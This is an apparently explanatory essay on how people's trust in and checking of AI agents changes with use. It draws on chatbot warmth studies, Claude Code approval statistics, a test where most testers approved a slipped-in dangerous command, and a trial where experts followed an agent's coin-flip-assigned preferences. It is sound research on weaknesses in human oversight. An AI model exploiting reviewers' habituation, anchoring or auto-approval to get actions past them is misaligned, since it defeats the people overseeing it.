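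Seven of the ten students with the accurate robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten with the inaccurate robot and two of the ten whose robot gave no answers. But only one student in the whole experiment said they would trust the robot to be there when they needed support.

Scores for affective trust may have been so low that competence had little chance to affect them. Manor and colleagues think this highly unlikely, because the same robot had raised affective trust in earlier work by behaving attentively. That earlier result shows that the scores can rise, but a comparison between groups of ten could easily miss a modest effect of competence. They also cite a very small effect size, reported as 0.004, but the F statistic beside it implies about 0.036, which is nine times as large, though still small.

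### Warmth, human-likeness and personal details

The evidence about chatbots is weaker. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

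Yazan and colleagues emphasise that when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm (p = .030). The estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), so warmth may have made people more likely to agree with it in general. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. That seemed to depend mostly on the person, since 82 participants opened non-AI pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

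Making a chatbot seem human can also have less effect on trust than designers might hope. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested this with 1,256 people who received investment advice from a chatbot. The study varied the chatbot's picture (a human photo or a computer), name ("David" or a code) and way of communicating (human or machine-like). None of these cues had a significant direct effect on cognitive or affective trust. But participants who perceived the chatbot as more human-like reported more cognitive trust (a correlation of 0.39) and more affective trust (0.59).

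As in Klein and Utz's survey, people who see the software as more human may also be more inclined to trust it, so making it look more human wouldn't necessarily increase trust. The eight designs together explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness, so a stronger manipulation might have had an effect.

*Understanding affective trust in AI*, a doctoral dissertation, defines affective trust as how comfortable people feel with an AI application. In 21 of 24 tests, people who thought an application was more benevolent felt more comfortable with it, even after controlling for cognitive trust and familiarity. But telling participants that an application was intended for human welfare didn't make them think it was more benevolent.

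In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) combined warmth with personal details. They asked 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. For some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments through their own job, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualisation.

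Neither technique changed trust significantly, and the plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and contextualisation alone each reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Combining them removed most of this reduction, and the assistant that used both was not significantly less persuasive than the plain one. Between 54% and 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, and there was no detectable difference between the four versions.

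Warmth may still affect trust, even though the experiment found no effect. Participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one. Yazan and colleagues also relied on surface cues such as emojis. The robotic dog adapted its behavior to each student, which may matter more than praising someone's question. Participants also had nothing to lose in the flood scenario, because the city was fictional.

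The experiment also did not test memory as Ruth experiences it. Its assistant used details that participants had entered a few minutes earlier, whereas products such as ChatGPT can store information about a user and use it later. An agent can have warmth and a human name from the first day, but its memory accumulates, so memory is the social feature most likely to make a feeling of security grow with use. An agent that remembers that a bride is allergic to walnuts may seem to care about Ruth's business. It will also plan the menu better, so some of the extra trust would be reasonable. An experiment would have to separate these effects, for example by comparing an agent that mentions what it remembers with one that uses the same information without mentioning it.

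### Whether the feeling survives errors

Research on working relationships suggests that feeling-based trust is harder to damage than rational trust. One reason is that a mistake is often weak evidence of someone's intentions. A colleague who sends the wrong file has probably not stopped caring about you. Feelings may also lead people to treat a mistake as bad luck. Lee and See also suggest that trust with several bases can be quite stable, while trust with only one can be volatile. If Ruth trusted her agent only because of its record, a bad payment would damage the only basis for her trust.

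The evidence for AI is more indirect. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people were more forgiving of errors when a chatbot was more human-like. They also cite work by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse advice. The attentive dog kept students' trust despite its failures, and trust in the chatbot Tobi fell less after a loss when Tobi talked like a friend than when it talked like a servant.

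Other research gives less reason to expect trust to be resilient. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could delegate control of a pump. Trust dropped quickly when performance declined, whether people knew they were delegating to a machine or thought they were delegating to another person. The experiment did not try to create an emotional bond, so it doesn't refute the claim that such a bond makes trust resilient, but it shows that believing that the partner is human is not enough to protect trust.

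None of these results shows that feeling-based trust, once it has grown through use, survives errors that would lower rational trust. In the dog experiment, students saw the failures while they were still getting to know the dog. To test this, researchers would have to let both kinds of trust develop, introduce errors, and see whether people with more feeling-based trust lost less trust than others who had thought the agent equally competent.

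How well feeling-based trust survives a mistake could also depend on where the feeling came from. Ruth's calm after an uneventful few months might disappear when the agent pays a supplier twice, because it depended on nothing going wrong. Her neighbour's fondness for the character on the screen might survive the same mistake. Researchers who combined these reactions in one score could easily miss the difference and conclude that feeling-based trust is moderately resilient.

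### An agent with no warmth

If the company removed the agent's name, face and friendly tone, Ruth would see only a payee, an amount and a button. The lamp experiment suggests that she probably wouldn't come to feel that this agent would be there for her, however accurate it was. She could still come to feel that nothing needed checking, because even without a warm agent she could set doubts aside, go months without an alarm, or find the work too complicated to analyse. In the dog experiment, 68% of the students whose dog was competent but inattentive expressed high trust in its competence, which shows confidence but not necessarily a feeling of security.

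The chatbot experiments can't settle the question because even their neutral versions seemed fairly warm. Ordinary software gives a better idea of what might happen. Ruth's bank automatically pays the rent on her kitchen every month. She has never felt that the payment system cared about her, but she stopped thinking about it years ago. That is reasonable because the system sends the same amount to the same landlord each time, so its past payments are good evidence about the next one. Her agent has to interpret a new invoice each time. If the agent were as plain as the payment system and had gone as long without a visible mistake, she might feel just as safe, but with less reason.

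## How people's checking of agents changes with use

The company that runs Ruth's agent can count what she approves, rejects and interrupts, though researchers can't see how safe she feels. Anthropic has published counts like these for its coding agent, Claude Code. It has also run an experiment in which the agent gave experts one-sided arguments, and researchers elsewhere have tested how people respond to wrong answers from an AI system. None of these studies asked the same people repeatedly how they felt about an agent. They can show that people accept an AI system's actions and claims, and sometimes that they accept more over time, but feeling more secure is only one possible cause.

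### Why things get through

People may check agents less with use because checking takes time, and past a certain point it takes more time than it saves. Another possible cause is habituation. Someone who moves next to a railway line hears every train in the first week and hardly any by the third month, but a train with an unfamiliar horn would still wake them. This response to a new sound distinguishes habituation from tiredness.

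Persuasion is different because the person does check the agent's work. Suppose Ruth's agent recommends a new fish supplier and gives four good reasons. She reads them all, agrees, and approves the order. If the agent left out the reasons for staying with her old supplier, she has checked its recommendation using only the reasons it gave her.

The causes differ in what should make the person careful again.

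| Why something gets through | What should make the person careful again |
| --- | --- |
| Checking isn't worth the effort | Higher stakes, or news that the agent has changed |
| Tiredness | A rest |
| Habituation | A request that looks different |
| Persuasion | A good case for another option |
| Feeling of security | An alarming failure, but perhaps not a mild warning |

### Approving more and interrupting more

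In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest study of how checking changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The increase was gradual, which Anthropic took to suggest "a steady accumulation of trust".

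Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, which suggests they hadn't simply stopped overseeing it. They stepped in during around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users, who had around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user approves each step and can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have little need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, which requires some attention to what it is doing.

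This is good evidence that experienced users in general don't stop paying attention, but it is weaker evidence about any particular session, because both figures are averages. If nobody ever interrupted an auto-approved session, interruptions in the remaining sessions would have to rise from about 6% of turns to 15% to produce the published averages. That would be a large increase, but experienced users also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. So it could be true that some people watch closely while others leave the agent running unattended.

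Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than checking on them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself classified the interruptions. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they added context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

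The difference between new and experienced users may also reflect different kinds of people in each group, a problem with most data of this kind. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most, from the start, to let an agent run. People who disliked handing over control may have left well before 750 sessions, and the average would then rise even if no individual had changed.

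Part of the pattern fits well with the idea that people check less to save effort. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. The evidence supports stepping in less as an agent gets better. This is also easier in software than in most other work, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. Anthropic suggests that people may stop approving each action more slowly, or in a different way, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

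Among Anthropic's business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving fewer steps may be sensible even though the work is harder, because a complex task can have hundreds of steps, and approving them one by one may take longer than testing the finished program. But that depends on whether anyone tested the program, which the figures don't cover.

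A feeling of security could also explain some of the rise in auto-approval, but it is probably not the main cause, because the same people did not, on average, become slower to step in.

### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a less reassuring finding, that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company published this figure while explaining why an automated check would replace most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that human review worked badly.

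Careful reviewers could have an approval rate of 97%, because most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. If only one command in a hundred deserved to be refused, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier approval rate of 93%. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether it rose because people were reading less or because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

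Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, thirteen times the rate for single commands. People who felt that nothing the agent did needed checking would presumably have approved its plans too. Habituation fits better, since plans appear less often than permission prompts and look different each time. The gap also fits users saving their effort for the checks that matter more, since a bad plan can waste an afternoon. But rejecting a plan is often a matter of taste. Users may turn down a safe plan because they wanted a different feature, so the 39% doesn't show that they would have noticed a dangerous one.

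By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

Habituation explains these rules poorly, because someone who no longer notices a prompt has little reason to go into the settings and remove it. People who write such a rule have noticed the prompts and decided that they are more trouble than they are worth, which may be reasonable at the time. But a rule written in June still applies in December, when a different model may be running the commands, and the user no longer sees a prompt that could remind them to reconsider.

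### One dangerous command

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

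The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was recognisable. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

This decline comes closest of anything in these studies to showing habituation directly, because the prompt kept recurring, nothing bad followed, and the testers' response weakened. But tiredness after 50 prompts could also explain it, as could the fact that testers had gathered some evidence that the commands were safe. On the simple estimate used for Ruth's payments, 50 harmless commands would lower the expected chance of a dangerous one to about 2%.

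That would be far too high to justify approving commands unread on a real project. At the rate Ruth values her time, reading a command for ten seconds costs about 11 cents. If a dangerous command would cost $5,000 and reading catches four in five, reading is worthwhile until the chance that a command is dangerous falls below about 1 in 36,000. The testers, however, were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. Saving effort could therefore explain much of their carelessness, and people protecting their own work might do considerably better.

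It explains the decline less well, because the testers had as little to lose at the start of the session as at the end. Something else must have changed, whether their alertness, their energy or their estimate of the danger. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving some testers a break and showing others the same command in an unfamiliar layout. The break should help testers who were tired, and the new layout should help those who had stopped paying attention because the commands looked familiar. Neither should do much for testers who had concluded from experience that the commands were safe.

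Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance because they had approved everything quickly from the start. The fall from 17% to 5% would then partly reflect which testers were left by that point.

Even at the start of a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Habituation to this agent's prompts can't explain that, because the testers had seen few of them. They may have already had the habit from years of accepting cookies and software updates without reading the notices. If so, much of people's failure to check a new agent may come from habits they formed before using it.

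The decline also happened within a single working session, so it doesn't show how months of using an agent affect people's checking. A tester who came back the next morning might have caught 17% again, or still only 5%. If alertness recovers overnight, checking could decline during each day without getting worse over months. Ruth might take several days to see 50 requests, which gives her more time to recover between them than the testers had, although getting nine at once at eleven at night would be closer to what they faced.

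### More output than anyone can read

A programmer who runs several agents at once has more output to check than one person can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. By August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

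Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the time an agent stands idle during a check also counts against checking.

People in this position would read less even if they were nervous about it, so reading less need not mean that they feel secure. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole chains of agents. This resembles the change among experienced Claude Code users from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole. It is sensible as long as the tools draw attention to the right things. An employee who watches a dashboard may see at once that an agent has stalled, but not that it has finished on time with the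 wrong answer.

Delegation can also make checking less effective. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which those who had AI assistance scored lower on comprehension tests, except when they used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. The trial didn't measure how well they caught an agent's errors, but someone who understands the code less well will probably miss more of them, even if they spend as long checking as before.

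### Experts who followed a coin flip

Experts in one recent trial were free to disagree with their agent but rarely did. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what, to analyse data with Claude Code. Each had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised productivity for a fictional farming cooperative, and recommend whether to expand or end it.

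*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that analysts faced during their work, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare farms by either of two standard methods, assess all member farms or only those in the programme, and count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

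Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Persuasion seems the most natural explanation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Someone who gives up a stated position after hearing an argument has at least noticed it. The agent was honest, but it argued for only one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

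Many analysts had no position to give up. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a discussion tends to pull later judgements towards it. An anchored analyst may never have weighed the two options. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". The fact that analysts repeated the agent's arguments doesn't settle this, because people who had gone along without thinking would also have needed reasons to write down when asked, and the agent's arguments were at hand.

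Going along with the agent may even have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, compares analyses done with the agent to those done without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without AI, and the median times were 65 and 90 minutes. An analyst who saw the agent write sound code had some reason to respect its opinions. If both options were defensible, thinking hard about them might also seem a poor use of time.

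This defence is flawed because the choices mattered to the cooperative. The coin flips behind the four analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst who saved effort on four decisions that each looked harmless could therefore let chance decide whether farmers kept the programme. The agent's preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069).

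In ordinary use, the agent may favour some options even when nobody has told it to. When the researchers ran it without such instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts in different organisations who used the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

The trial gives little support to the idea that felt security is the cause. The researchers recorded how much participants trusted AI, and IT之家 reports that neither this trust nor research experience, education or self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. But a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants also followed the agent 86% of the time on average, which left those who trusted it most little room to follow it more. And the task took about an hour, which was too short for anyone to grow attached to the agent.

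There are other reasons not to generalise too far. The agent was instructed to take sides, and everyone did the same task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. People might resist an agent more in fields they know well. Ruth, for example, would probably argue with an agent about how to price a wedding but defer to it on how to depreciate an oven.

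Research from before AI agents suggests that experience offers only limited protection. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

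People's own accounts are a poor way to find out why they check less. If Ruth says she stopped reading because the agent had proved reliable, she may be right, but she might say the same if she had just got used to pressing the button. Turner similarly concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

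Before people can check an answer, they have to notice that they aren't sure of it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this earlier step in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants got six difficult questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

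In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they had it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Participants with AI also got fewer questions right. Across the experiments without money at stake, they were correct 9% of the time, compared with 28% for people working alone. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given.

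Participants' confidence, by contrast, was higher with AI. In the second numbered study, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

The drop in "I don't know" answers could still have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it can't have been because the tool was unreliable. Whether it is sensible to rely on a tool depends on the evidence people have, and these participants may well have used AI systems that answered such questions correctly. When the researchers tried several leading models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone could reasonably, though wrongly, have assumed that this tool was about as good. The experiments show that people relied heavily on a tool that gave bad advice, but it is less clear whether they should have known better.

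Putting money at stake is a better test of economy of effort. In some versions, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI somewhat less often than participants with no money at stake (4.5 times in six instead of 5.3 in the third study) and got more answers right. Economy of effort predicts this response, but they still declined far less often than people without AI (8% against 41% in that study). By the published averages for the second study, participants with AI lost more than six cents a question, while those without it lost just over one.

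In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. Participants with no money at stake declined only 1% of the questions, while those who saw no AI answer declined 35%. Always-on agents present their work similarly. When Ruth finds an unrequested draft reply to a difficult client, approving it is easier than stopping to consider whether she knows what the client wants.

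Habituation can't explain much of this, since the effect was large after only six questions. Persuasion is possible, but the AI's answers were brief and offered little argument. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the point at which people feel they know enough, or may make committing to an answer seem less risky. They add that people may simply have trusted the AI. They didn't measure trust or record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere, so their results don't show which of these explanations is right.

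The confidence ratings are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a feeling of security, though participants were rating their confidence in their own answers, not in the AI. The ratings also suggest that such a feeling doesn't take months to form, since participants were much surer of themselves within six questions, using a tool whose name they never saw.

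## Why no model yet describes the loss

Approval rates, refusals and confidence ratings each measure one part of what happens to someone like Ruth. To find out whether a feeling of security has replaced her evidence, researchers would need a model of how the feeling and the evidence affect each other and what she checks, precise enough for data to disprove. Several groups have written equations for trust in machines, and some predict people's ratings quite well. But most treat trust as a single number that rises and falls with results, so they can't easily represent trust that no longer depends on results.

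### What a model would need

A model of Ruth's trust would need her estimate, based on the evidence, of how likely the agent is to get the next task right, her feeling of security, and her rate of checking, which is the share of the agent's actions she opens before approving them. Her willingness to rely on the agent would depend on the estimate and the feeling, and the weight of each could change with use.

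The model would then need rules for how each quantity changes the others. Checking should inform the estimate, since a payment Ruth never opens gives her little evidence. The estimate should affect checking depending on the stakes, as in the rule that compares *p* × *d* × *L* with *c*. If people feel safe because nothing has alarmed them, uneventful weeks should raise the feeling whether or not Ruth has opened anything. The feeling should make her check less often, and perhaps less carefully, as Lahno's view of trust suggests. A failure she notices should lower both the estimate and the feeling, but not necessarily by the same amount.

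Together these rules can form a loop in which Ruth feels safer, checks less, notices fewer faults and so feels safer still. Suppose the agent gets one email in 20 wrong and Ruth catches four in five of the faults in emails she opens. If she opens every email, she finds a fault in about one in 25. If she opens only one in ten, she finds a fault in about one in 250 of all the emails. Unless clients complain, the agent will then seem ten times better to her, even though it hasn't improved.

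In such a model, the loss of rational grounding would show up when bad news lowered Ruth's trust by less than her evidence warranted. Rousseau's diagram of a fixed band shows trust shifting from assessment to feeling but gives no rule for what drives the shift. Muntean's account explains when trust is rational but doesn't describe how people's trust actually changes.

### Models driven by results

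Lee and Moray published one of the first equations for trust in a machine in 1992. People running their simulated pasteurisation plant rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the model as

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁[*P*(*t*) + φ₂*P*(*t* − 1)] + *A*₂[*F*(*t*) + φ₃*F*(*t* − 1)] + *a*(*t*)

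Trust *T* at trial *t* depends on trust at the previous trial, on the plant's performance *P* and any fault *F* in this trial and the last, and on random noise *a*. *A*₁ and *A*₂ set how much performance and faults matter, and φ₁ sets how much trust carries over. If φ₁ were 0.7, and ignoring the terms for the previous trial's performance and faults, a fault that lowered trust by two points would still lower it by 1.4 points at the next trial and by about a third of a point five trials after the fault. The thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were similarly spread over several trials.

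The weights in this equation never change, so a fault in the sixtieth trial lowers trust by as much as the same fault in the second. For the equation to describe someone whose trust gradually stops responding to faults, *A*₂ would have to shrink towards zero with use, and the model has no rule for that. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these parts. They also describe a later model by Gao and Lee, in which people prefer the machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. That model includes the decision to rely, which is needed to describe Ruth's case, but someone has to supply figures for the capabilities of both the machine and the person.

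*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) treats trust as an estimate that builds up from experience. The model keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and predicts that trust will equal α/(α + β). Each success adds *w*<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to β. The estimate used for Ruth's payments is the special case in which both totals start at 1 and every result adds 1.

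People can also weigh successes and failures differently, and most of the people Guo and Yang studied gave failures more weight. If each success has a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50, trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time eventually settles at 78%. With the weights reversed, it settles at 96%. The model can therefore describe people who stay too wary or too trusting no matter how many of the agent's results they see.

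Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in images from the drones. The drones flagged possible threats but made mistakes, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for one by Xu and Dudek. The comparison put Xu and Dudek's model at a disadvantage because it normally also uses data on when people step in, and Guo and Yang gave all three models only the record of performance. Guo and Yang's model also needed regular reports from the user. Its error was 0.059 when people reported their trust every two trials and 0.085 when they reported it every 25.

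In the model, each new result changes trust less as the record grows. This makes sense only while the agent stays the same, as the model assumes it does. Suppose Ruth has checked 2,000 payments without finding an error when an update makes the agent get 1 in 50 wrong. After another 100 payments, two of them wrong, a plain count would put the failure rate at about 1 in 1,050. Even if Ruth had no feeling of security, this estimate would be far too low because most of her evidence would be about the old version. A weaker response to failure can therefore come from counting outdated evidence, as well as from a feeling that ignores evidence.

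A different rule avoids this problem by letting old evidence fade. Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, use

*T*(*t* + 1) = *T*(*t*) + γ[*E*(*t*) − *T*(*t*)]

where *E* is the latest experience and γ is 0.25, so that trust moves a quarter of the way towards each new experience. They tested the model with 45 people who played four sessions of a bluffing card game with advice from a small humanoid robot. *E* combined the accuracy of the robot's advice with whether people overrode it, how risky the situation was and how uncertain they were about its failures. People's own trust ratings predicted the model's scores, though some of the agreement may come from starting the model with each person's questionnaire answers.

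Under this rule, an experience from 20 steps ago has almost no influence. That works for an agent that changes often, but not for a payment where Ruth would need about 2,000 clean runs. One failure would cut her trust by a quarter, no matter how many good payments she had read.

### Trust as a hidden state

Nobody can observe Ruth's trust directly, and she won't rate it after every email. Some models therefore treat trust as a hidden variable and estimate it from what people do. In Xu and Dudek's model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, trust at each step equals the previous trust plus a constant, a term for the robot's performance and a term for any change in that performance. The chance that the person intervenes depends partly on their trust.

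The constant could make trust rise gradually even when performance doesn't justify it, which is a little like a feeling of security that grows with use. But the constant doesn't depend on how many uneventful runs there have been or how many of them the person checked. The model also estimates trust from how rarely someone steps in, so if Ruth stepped in less because she was tired, the estimate of her trust would probably rise.

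Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, set out to model reliance as an emotional process. Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of 20 tasks. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. After each task, they learned whether they had been right. The researchers analysed data from 245 of the participants.

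In the resulting model, each person is in one of three hidden trust states. The chance that they move to another state depends on their current state, the new task and the last feedback. The chance that they then accept the AI's advice depends on the state they are now in and on the same task and feedback. The model predicted people's choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh expected costs and benefits.

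Li and colleagues describe trust as an emotion, but their equations would be the same if the three states were rough estimates of the AI's accuracy. The better fit suggests that earlier experience has a lasting influence on what people accept, but it doesn't show that the influence is emotional. The states also don't record how much evidence a person has seen. Someone who reached the highest state after three good results would be as likely to leave it after a failure as someone who had seen 2,000 good results, if both faced the same task.

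Another kind of model, the drift-diffusion model, separates a person's initial bias from their judgement of the case at hand. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits, and then chooses. The starting point represents the bias, and the drift rate represents how fast the evidence builds up for one option. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted such a model to choices by 102 Colombian students, who read 30 imagined situations and said whether they would prefer guidance from an AI or a person. Starting points were close to neutral (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1). The drift was towards AI for factual questions and towards people for social ones.

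Researchers could fit this kind of model to Ruth's approvals in the first week and again in the third month. If her starting point had moved towards "approve", she would be partly deciding before she looked. The model wouldn't show why it had moved, because 300 good drafts would also give a careful person reason to start closer to approval. The students' choices can't explain the shift either, since each concerned a separate hypothetical situation and none had any consequences.

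### Models that make room for feeling

Trust can resist evidence when past trust holds it up. In a model by Akash and colleagues, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, trust moves towards the latest experience, a running average of the person's past trust, and an expectation they brought with them. After a bad result, someone whose trust has long been high therefore loses less of it. But the expectation doesn't change during an interaction, so it can't represent a growing feeling, and the running average could represent any kind of inertia.

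Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, connect feeling to evidence more directly. They draw on active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep surprises small. On their account, trusting a robot means having a sense of control over it, because you can predict how it will respond to what you do. In active inference, "precision" is a person's confidence that an action will have the result they expect. The theory holds that people feel good when their prediction errors fall faster than expected and bad when errors unexpectedly rise, and that precision should rise or fall accordingly.

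If Ruth expects to find four mistakes in the agent's second week and finds one, she should feel pleased and become more confident. By the third month, she expects no mistakes and notices none. The agent can no longer do better than she expects, so the pleasant feeling should fade while her confidence stays high. This fits Nguyen's view that trust may not feel like anything in particular. It could also explain how she stays confident without checking the agent's work, since a mistake in an email she never opens won't surprise her unless somebody complains.

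This account would give a testable prediction about Ruth only if someone specified what she predicts, how much each kind of error matters to her, and how uncertain she must be before she opens a draft. Schoeller and colleagues suggest that boredom could be a sign of relying on a system too little and surprise a sign of relying on it too much. The first suggestion seems doubtful in Ruth's case, because someone who is bored with approval requests may well be approving them without reading them.

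Computer scientists who build trust into software have tried adding a term for benevolence. *The impact of benevolence in computational trust* (Urbano, Rocha and Oliveira, 2013) estimates another agent's ability and benevolence separately. *The impact of competence and benevolence in a computational model of Trust* (Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues, 2018) defines benevolence as the average outcome of one agent's own dealings with another, and competence as the average outcome across all available evidence, including other agents' reports. Trustworthiness is the average of the two.

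If Ruth used this formula, her agent's benevolence score would be its record with her, and its competence score would draw on both that record and its record with other caterers. Both scores are counts of results, so a failed payment would lower benevolence as directly as competence. Although benevolence is a kind of care, nothing in its score could stay high when the results were bad.

In simulations by Deljoo and colleagues, benevolence rose from 0.22 after 20 rounds to 0.31 after 50 and 0.86 after 100. They take this to confirm that benevolence grows in long relationships. An average doesn't rise just because it covers more cases, so either the simulated agents behaved better over time, or the calculation produced higher scores simply because there were more interactions. The second would be closer to a feeling that grows with familiarity, but since no people took part, it would be a feature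 of the program rather than a finding about trust.

Granatyr, Gomes and colleagues observe that most applications of computational trust leave out emotion. Their model adds the user's personality. Personality may help explain why Ruth and her neighbour trusted their agents differently from the first day, but Ruth's probably hasn't changed much in three months, so it probably doesn't explain why her trust has changed.

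### Beliefs that don't move

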